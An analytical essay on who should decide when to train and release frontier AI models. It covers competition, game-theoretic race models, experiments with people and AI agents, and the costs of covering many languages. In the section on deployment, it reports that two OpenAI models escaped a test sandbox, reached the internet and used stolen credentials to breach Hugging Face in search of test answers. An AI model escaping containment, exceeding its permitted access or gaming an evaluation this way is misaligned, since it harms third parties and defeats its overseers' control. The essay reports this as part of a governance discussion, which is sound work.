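# Who decides when to build and release more capable AI models: competition, company restraint and collective bodies

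## The claim that companies should not decide alone

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each largely decides for itself when to train a bigger one and when to release it to the public. Critics want a wider group to decide. A 2023 study of how well AI systems read languages other than English includes a short statement of their case.

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the civil liberties non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, concludes that multi-stakeholder bodies are "much better positioned than companies" to determine when the risks of building multilingual language models are worth taking. These bodies bring together companies, governments, civil society, researchers and affected people. Multilingual models learn from text in dozens or hundreds of languages at once, so that what they pick up from English can help them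 with languages that have little digital text. Nicholas and Bhatia describe two options for a company with such a model. It can release the model early and without guardrails, leaving people who speak the poorly served languages to live with its mistakes. Or it can ship only what works in English and wait for better data and tools, which would take a great deal of money and time and would widen the gap between English speakers and everyone else. They call both scenarios "lose-lose". Meanwhile, the incentives favour bigger models with more languages. Meta had trained a model on over 200, and Google responded within months with a plan for 1,000.

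That sentence closes their main text, and they give no separate argument for it. The nearby support is only about companies, which have set the field's norms through what they build and release. Those norms may run against the public interest. For example, OpenAI disclosed some information about the training data for GPT-3 but almost none for GPT-4. This is some evidence that companies decide badly, but not that anyone else would decide well.

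The study was also narrower than its last sentence suggests. Nicholas and Bhatia considered only automated content analysis, software that extracts information or themes from text, as when a social network looks for hate speech or an employer screens CVs. The harms they had in mind were a post wrongly deleted by a moderation system or a visa application misread by software. Their claim was only later extended to catastrophic risk, where the harms are much greater. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its examples include expert help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control.

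Extending the argument to catastrophes changes it in two ways. Nicholas and Bhatia ask for appeals, with human reviewers who know the language, so that a company can restore a post it wrongly deleted. An appeal can't undo an epidemic, so the case for deciding carefully beforehand is stronger than it was in 2023. But the gap between a company's interests and the public's may be smaller, because a large enough catastrophe would harm the company's own staff, whereas a company that misreads Amharic posts suffers little itself.

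### Five premises

Spelled out, the claim needs five premises:

1. Competition rewards scaling, which means making a model more capable by using more computing power, data or parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).
2. A company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to change what the industry builds.
3. Much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people outside the company.
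4. Whether a risk is justified is partly a question of values.
5. A collective body would answer that question better than a company does.

The point about holding back alone comes from the developers, not from Nicholas and Bhatia, who do not lay out the argument this way. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by 2026 the developers' staff and executives were saying no single company could safely slow down.

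AI models have grown quickly in scale and cost. Google trained its BERT model in 2018 on about 3.3 billion words, and by Nicholas and Bhatia's account anyone could repeat this for a few thousand dollars of computing. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on half a trillion words, and models of that size cost millions or tens of millions of dollars. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of a leading model in the hundreds of millions, with growth of about 3.5 times a year since 2020. These figures don't establish whether competition drives the growth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. They also write that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these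 work over time.

AI products can harm outsiders, for example when someone uses one to make sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim suffers the harm, but the company's cost of developing the product does not include it. Economists call this a market failure, and it gives the company less reason to prevent the harm than society as a whole has. The company still has some reason to prevent it, since lawsuits and a bad reputation cost money.

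People in the industry have stated the premise about values more bluntly than the others, though not intentionally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the autumn of 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cited polling in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. The poll does not show that the public would refuse Altman's trade if the benefits were spelled out. Still, better testing would not settle the disagreement. It might show how often a model helps someone do damage, but not how much damage is tolerable in return for, say, faster medical research. Bengio and colleagues leave that question open, writing that for models too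 weak to be dangerous the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, but that this depends on the risk tolerance of whoever decides.

The points about competition, restraint by a single company and harm to outsiders show that companies have poor incentives, but not that a collective body would decide better. Companies could keep the decision under better incentives, for instance if developers had to pay for the damage their models do, though Bengio and colleagues note that such harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice. Developers also know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of that to themselves. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A body that overruled a company might therefore know less than the company and act later. It might also answer to someone with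 their own interests. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing of AI companies because he does not want a regulator under White House control.

Adding the premise about values still leaves a gap in the argument. If acceptable risk is partly a matter of values, technical knowledge alone does not entitle a company to decide it, but whose values should count and whether a committee would represent them any better are still open questions. So the fifth premise, on which the argument mostly depends, needs its own evidence.

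### Training, internal use and release

Nicholas and Bhatia's two bad outcomes both concern what a company rolls out, but their closing sentence is about what it builds. Much of the later debate also switches between building and rolling out without distinguishing them. It helps to treat training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it as separate decisions.

The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. People who write rules need a more precise definition. California's legislators set a threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or computing power, so the boundary moves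 as the technology does. With a numerical threshold, a developer can tell before training starts whether the rule applies. But the number goes out of date, and it doesn't account for the gains from letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. The legislators seem to have expected some of this, since they told a state agency to review the definition every year.

A company has the least information about a model when it decides to train it. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, so they get much of the evidence about its risks only after paying to train it. Training also produces a model worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

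Deployment means using a model internally or releasing it to customers and the public. Internal use can harm other companies even though no customer touches the model, as an incident from July 2026 shows. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a body that reviewed models only before public release would have missed it. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype, but this did not reverse the breach.

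California's law does cover models used only inside the company. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment, but the law has separate requirements for it. Large developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively themselves, and must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use. They must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model.

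A company can offer a model through its own app or let other firms' software send requests to it. In both cases the model stays on computers that the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. A company gives up this control if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's knowledge. Hosting sites can take down the copies they hold, which will stop many casual misusers, but they cannot remove copies on private machines or other sites. Someone with a copy can fine-tune it until the safeguards are gone and share the result, and nobody has to install a corrected version if the developer publishes one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management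 Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take back weights it has already published.

That is a reason to hesitate before publishing weights, but hesitating could hurt people who speak neglected languages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, list among the benefits of open weights that outsiders can adapt a model to languages that commercial developers might ignore. An irreversible release is therefore also a way to avoid the English-only outcome that Nicholas and Bhatia feared, though how far it helps at the frontier is less clear. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which they count as a barrier to misuse but which presumably hinders small language communities too.

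### What kind of body

Proposals for a multi-stakeholder body tend to be vague about how much power it would have over companies, which could be a great deal or none. What a company may still do after the body reaches a conclusion depends on which of four roles the body has.

Some bodies only advise. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and civil society groups and companies reviewed the drafts. The panel gave technical feedback but endorsed no policy. The report makes no recommendations and does not require developers to change what they do.

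Other bodies write standards for what a careful developer should do. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies were planning such a body in September 2026, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A body designed by three developers would be multi-stakeholder only if they gave other groups seats. Companies can also agree on standards without founding a body. That autumn, the White House and several leading developers issued a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) described in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation.

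An auditing body checks whether a particular company or model meets a standard. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as aiming to create a body that would test advanced models before deployment, so the planned authority may also do this job. An auditor can embarrass a company by publishing a failed test, but the company can still release the model unless a law or contract attaches consequences to failing.

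A decision-making body must be able to say yes or no and enforce its decision. The US government came close to being such a body for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. By Nolan's account, export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model, with few published rules in either case. The government exercised this power without the many stakeholders. OpenAI itself had called in June for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

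Nicholas and Bhatia urge standards bodies, regulators and others to convene discussions about standards and guardrails. The coordinators they suggest include the United Nations and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards that companies can choose to adopt. Their closing sentence, about who should "determine" when risks are worth taking, reads like a call for a body that decides, but the recommendation it belongs to is much weaker. One can support all of it and still think the company should make the final decision to train or release a model.

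## What competitive pressure is and when it forces a race

A company that holds back alone loses under some patterns of gains and losses, but under others it would do better to hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, money, staff or influence that a developer faces if it slows down while rivals do not. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) illustrates the high stakes with multi-billion-dollar valuations and the growing pay of leading researchers, such as the package of over $200 million with which Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple.

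Other motives also speed companies up, and they would remain if the competition went away. A founder may want to build the most capable system in history. Investors want a return even from a company without rivals, and they have invested heavily. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that the AI story underpinned roughly 40% of the stock market. Governments fear that another country will get ahead, which would be a loss to their own country rather than to any one company. If all of a company's rivals stopped for a year, a company driven only by competitive pressure would be willing to stop too, while one with these other motives might not. In practice the motives mix, since investors can also move their money to whichever company is fastest.

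*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model from November 2026, similarly divides the obstacles to slowing down into discounting (a preference for rewards that come sooner), the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest with rivals. Only the contest with rivals is competitive pressure. A lone developer would still be impatient and have little reason to count other people's losses, so ending the competition would not by itself slow development to the pace the public wants.

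### A game between two companies

The AI workers who petitioned for a slowdown in July 2026 blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Axios called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Game theorists use that name only for a particular pattern of payoffs. Suppose companies A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each must either hold back or race. If both make the same choice, they split the prize evenly. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. Racing also harms both companies, perhaps through lawsuits or lost public trust. The expected harm to each is 20 if one races and 30 if both do. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

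| Lower harm | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 / 50 | −20 / 80 |
| A races | 80 / −20 | 20 / 20 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 20 instead of −20 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 20 each, though each would get 50 if both held back.

Now raise the expected harm to 60 for a lone racer and 80 for two.

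| Higher harm | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 / 50 | −60 / 40 |
| A races | 40 / −60 | −30 / −30 |

If B holds back, A now gets 50 by holding back and only 40 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race, because it loses 30 rather than 60. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, where either both companies hold back or both race, and neither gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on how much they trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do the same.

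The games differ in how much harm a company adds by racing. Racing always wins a company an extra 50 of the prize, so the company gains by racing unless doing so adds more than 50 to the harm it suffers. In the lower-harm game, racing adds 20 if the rival holds back and 10 if the rival is already racing. In the higher-harm game, it adds 60 and 20. If the harm were instead 60 with one company racing and 120 with both, joining a race would also add 60, and each company would hold back whatever the other did. A company can therefore have reason to race even when the technology is very dangerous, as long as it thinks the danger would be nearly as great if it held back.

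The two games need different remedies. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back gains most by racing, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 30 for racing would turn the lower-harm game into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 40 would make holding back the better choice in every case. In the assurance game, inspections could be enough if they convinced each company that the other was holding back. A body that could inspect companies but not punish them would therefore be useful in the assurance game but nearly useless in the prisoner's dilemma.

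Repetition makes the dilemma easier to escape. Developers face a similar choice with each new model, so a company can respond to a rival's racing by racing from then on. In the lower-harm game, a company that cheats by racing gains 30 once (80 instead of 50) and then loses 30 in every later round (20 instead of 50). Cheating brings no net gain if the company gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. But the threat of retaliation depends on there being later rounds, and a company that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to care about them.

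The payoffs also leave out everyone but the two companies. If all the harm fell on outsiders, each company would get 50 whether both raced or both held back. Racing would then be a problem for the public but not for the companies.

### Racing to the precipice

In reality, more than two developers compete, and each has more than two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which any number of teams choose how much safety to give up for speed.

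Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity here is close to competitive pressure, but it would also include a team's belief that its rivals would misuse the technology. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

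When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. With enmity *e* between teams, winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity or more teams means less safety.

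Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
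| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has no such reason and chooses a medium level of safety. However, when enmity is below its maximum and capability matters little, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

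More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but this rule also has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race slightly safer. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams gamble under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Because more teams are usually more dangerous, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

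The 2013 model fits today's industry poorly in one respect. Its race has a definite end, and each team sets its precautions once, with no chance to see what the others do and respond. Developers now release one AI model after another, and nobody knows whether any release will end the race.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, looked for ways out of the race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe competition over safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in making systems safe, secure and beneficial. Companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

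Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. The company should cooperate if

*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if it cooperates alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff if it defects alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect).

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other more, they gain more from cooperating together, a company loses less by cooperating alone, it gains less by exploiting a rival's cooperation, and everyone loses more if nobody cooperates. In the worked game, raising the harms cut the reward for exploiting a rival from 80 to 40 and the payoff from mutual racing from 20 to −30, both of which favour restraint. It also lowered the payoff from lone restraint from −20 to −60, which is why cooperation in the higher-harm game still requires so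 much trust.

The factors influence one another. A company that shows how it works gives others grounds to trust it, and they may then be more open in return, but distrust spreads in the same way. A close race makes cooperation harder because a company gains more from a small advantage. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder. A company that sees little risk sees little harm in racing, and a more cautious rival that knows this will expect it not to cooperate. Askell and colleagues add that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse. A policymaker who doesn't know which game companies are in would therefore be safer planning for the dilemma.

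Their analysis assumes that being first is worth a good deal, and they admit this may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. If that held for AI, companies would gain less from speed and feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Some collective action problems are also not worth solving. Ending a price war, for example, would help the sellers but not their customers. A slowdown is worth organising only if racing harms the public more than it benefits them through better or cheaper products.

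### Companies that can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable model is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

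Whether joint restraint or racing can last depends on the "effective hazard", a single constant rate that summarizes the rising danger of an endless race. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), joint restraint cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, joint restraint can last but racing cannot. Between these boundaries, either can last. For example, if safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), with α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

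In the low-risk zone, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together (developing no faster than safety research allows), so they would gain nothing from agreeing to pace. This is not a prisoner's dilemma. When pacing together earns them more, there is still no dilemma, because each company can see the other speed up and immediately do the same. This removes the temptation to cheat, so the threat of a race is enough to keep both pacing.

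In the middle zone, the companies are in something like an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a company with a small lead tries slowing down against a rival that always races. The company earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both companies racing. Above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

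Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company could speed up for months on unreleased models before a rival noticed, and would then keep the lead it had built. In the middle zone, pacing holds only if rivals notice a speed-up soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies to follow unreleased models could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models let companies respond differently to what they learn. In the 2013 model, a company that discovers a close rival can only cut its own precautions. In the 2026 model, it can also hold back as long as its rival does, and race if the rival breaks their understanding. Publishing how capable each company's AI models are could therefore help if companies have such an understanding to enforce, and do harm if they don't.

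Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how great the danger is and care only about profit. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about others' losses. They also treat the speed of safety research as fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players, does the same but names investment in safety as a natural extension. Neither model lets developers pay for more safety research, which they could do without slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing, although even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

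### Experiments with people and AI agents

All of these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people play. Their 338 participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more each round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which tied players split, but a winner risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

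The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% versions, and they found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The rules suggest why a maximum risk of 90% might not frighten people much. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it. That player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe and about 7 if both always chose Unsafe.

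Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In their fullest analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The researchers had not planned these tests beforehand, so the results need repeating. Unlike in the worked game, a player's risk in the experiment fell on that player alone. The experiment can therefore show that people take risks to avoid losing, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

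Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models and added versions with three to five players. Before interpreting the results, they tested whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for the two choices could alter what a model did later, even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted differently to risk and to their opponents. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, so the experiment does not clearly support the prediction that crowded races are more dangerous. It is also only weak evidence against that prediction, because the models played so inconsistently.

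*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations relevant to safety, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their development while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. The models disagreed even though the scenario gave them the payoffs, which real developers have to estimate.

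### Whether the companies want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky rejects the idea that AI companies wish they could slow down but dare not. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. His wife is the company's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many of the players don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expected only a slight slowdown. He compared a worried developer to someone surrounded by tigers, who isn't betraying a partner in a prisoner's dilemma by fighting back.

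The worked game can represent his view. Suppose B thinks racing does no harm. By its own estimate, B gains 50 by racing whatever A does, so it races. A still believes in the higher harms, but it knows B will race, so it races too and loses 30 instead of 60. More trust would not help, because A already predicts B correctly. An agreement would not appeal to B either, since B sees no harm to avoid.

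Karnofsky is right that this is a different problem from a prisoner's dilemma. His view counts against relying on voluntary agreements, but it doesn't support leaving the decision to companies. Only an outside authority, or somebody who persuaded B that the danger was real, could change B's choice. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that reaching a low level of risk would require government policy, with everyone following the same rules.

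It is harder to judge whether Karnofsky describes the industry correctly. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019, when OpenAI and DeepMind had fewer competitors and more anxious leaders, and that some executives might still be more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky partly agreed about 2019, but thought that even then a withdrawal by worried people would have had only a moderate effect. He doubted that executives were hiding their worry, and said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers in China secretly wanted to slow down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, executives including Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis voiced support for pacing the frontier in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for it. That makes Karnofsky's account less convincing than it was in 2025. But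 an executive risks little by saying that everyone should slow down, and a single large developer that disagreed could keep the others racing.

### Customers, courts and a comfortable lead

A more optimistic objection is that safety is profitable, because customers prefer products that work and courts can make companies pay for damage. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

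In the lower-harm game, restraint is the better choice in every case only if customers and courts would take more than 40 from a company that races. This is plausible for ordinary faults, since a business that buys an unreliable model can switch to another. It is less plausible for a catastrophe, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, the victims may not be customers, and a company can't pay out more than it has. A company worth 20 would lose no more from a bill for 40 than from a bill for 20, so the larger bill wouldn't deter it any more.

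For companies to compete on safety, safety measures also have to take little money or time. Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic can develop inexpensive safeguards that others will copy, and that a reputation for responsibility will help it recruit. Better protection against misuse might spread this way, but a year's delay probably would not, because its main drawback is the time lost to rivals.

A company that is far enough ahead may still be able to delay, and the models support this up to a point. When everyone in the model of Armstrong and colleagues knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 at an enmity of 1 therefore gives a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader will sometimes stop and let its rival catch up, but only if safety research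 is not too far behind. Otherwise the leader keeps racing, because waiting would give up too much growth while the danger continued.

Large leads are also rare when many teams compete. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the leader in the 2013 model takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1. A lead that large occurs in one race out of four with two teams, but in one out of 32 with five, which was Wiblin's rough count of the top developers in 2025.

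## The competition to cover more languages

Developers also compete on how many languages their models cover. In 2022, Meta covered 200 languages and Google planned to cover 1,000, a contest that Nicholas and Bhatia called an arms race. They objected that it rewarded the number of languages over how well a model worked in each. They also found it unclear what either company meant by a model "working" in a language.

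Companies have commercial reasons to add languages. Over half of AI users speak a language other than English, according to *ATLAS*, a post on Google's research blog (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026). Maintaining a single model for all markets is also cheaper than maintaining a separate one for each. But some languages are worth much more to a company than others. In Nicholas and Bhatia's figures, the few dozen languages with a medium amount of digital text, such as Hindi and Portuguese, have 2.7 billion speakers. The hundreds of low-resource languages, such as Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, have 0.5 billion speakers and little text to train or test a model on. A company looking for customers would work on Hindi long before Amharic, but each adds one to the number of languages it can advertise.

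Some recent claims about language coverage give no number. When Seah, Zheng and colleagues recorded which languages developers said they supported, for *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the developers of the two large closed models in the test called them multilingual without naming any languages. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised that models needed stronger multilingual abilities and that under-represented languages needed tests, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

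### How one language helps another

A language model learns which words tend to appear near one another. Nicholas and Bhatia imagine a researcher who wants to collect Hindi tweets about the weather. A model trained only on Hindi may never have seen "thaand" (cold) near "shaal" (shawl), so it could miss a tweet about putting on a shawl in August. A multilingual model may have seen "thaand" near "cold", "shaal" near "shawl", and "cold" near "shawl" in English text, so it can connect the two Hindi words through English. Borrowed words, numbers and web addresses that appear in several languages provide more such links.

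The same links can carry over English meanings that don't fit. English speakers associate doves with peace, but the Basque word for dove, "uso", can be an insult. A model that has rarely seen Basque speakers use the word might overlook it in a call for violence. Models can also miss meanings that come from local politics. "Bangladeshi Muslim" is neutral in many places, but in Assamese, a language of northeast India, it can be a coded slur that casts local Muslims as foreigners.

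Developers who don't have enough native text in a language often add machine translations from English. Translated text also gets into training data by accident, because there is so much of it on the web. Translated sentences differ from what native speakers write, and the tests may be translated too. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 26 languages, but only with questions translated from English. A model can therefore be trained on translations and score well on translated tests before anyone has checked how well it handles ordinary native writing.

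The cause of a multilingual model's mistake can be hard to find. Google researchers discovered that their tool for detecting abusive comments flagged Italian tweets containing "sfiga", which means bad luck. Only three of its training examples contained that string of letters, and two of them were labelled hate speech because they used "sfigati", an insult meaning losers. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that a multilingual model might carry the mistake into Turkish and flag the word for "unlucky". An engineer who searched the Turkish training data would not find the cause.

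### The curse of multilinguality

A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters. Languages can share some of these parameters, since many words and grammatical patterns have counterparts in other languages, but each language also has unique features. As developers add languages, the model has less room for those features and gets worse at each language unless they make it larger. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

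Languages compete for space in a model's vocabulary, the limited list of words and word pieces it reads and writes with. Developers usually choose these by how often they occur in the training text. Since most of that text is English, the list may include a rare English word like "riposte" but not "escritorio", the ordinary Spanish word for a desk. It may even lack a letter used to write Tigrinya.

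Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, the research paper behind the Google post, measured the curse. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters in 774 separate experiments and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and *L*∞ is the part that no amount of training removes. *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text in each language. The other letters are constants. The middle term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss from limited text. Longpre and colleagues found that φ was 0.11 and ψ was −0.04. Adding languages therefore raises the loss from limited size but slightly lowers the loss from limited text, because what the model learns from one language helps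 it with others.

Suppose a developer goes from 50 languages to 200 and changes nothing else. The middle term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, while the last term shrinks by about 5%. To restore the original quality in every language with the least computing power, the developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The computing power for training is proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original amount.

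By the same formula, going from Meta's 200 languages to Google's 1,000 would require a model about 1.5 times as large and 4.8 times the computing power. This estimate goes far beyond the data behind the formula, which came from mixtures of at most 50 languages with equal amounts of text in each. Most of the thousand languages don't have that much text.

More languages therefore create some pressure for larger models, as Nicholas and Bhatia suggested, but not much, because most of the extra computing power goes to processing more text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of a leading model grows about 3.5-fold a year. On these figures, quadrupling the number of languages would raise a developer's costs by roughly one year's growth. The main reasons for building bigger models would remain even if developers stopped competing over languages.

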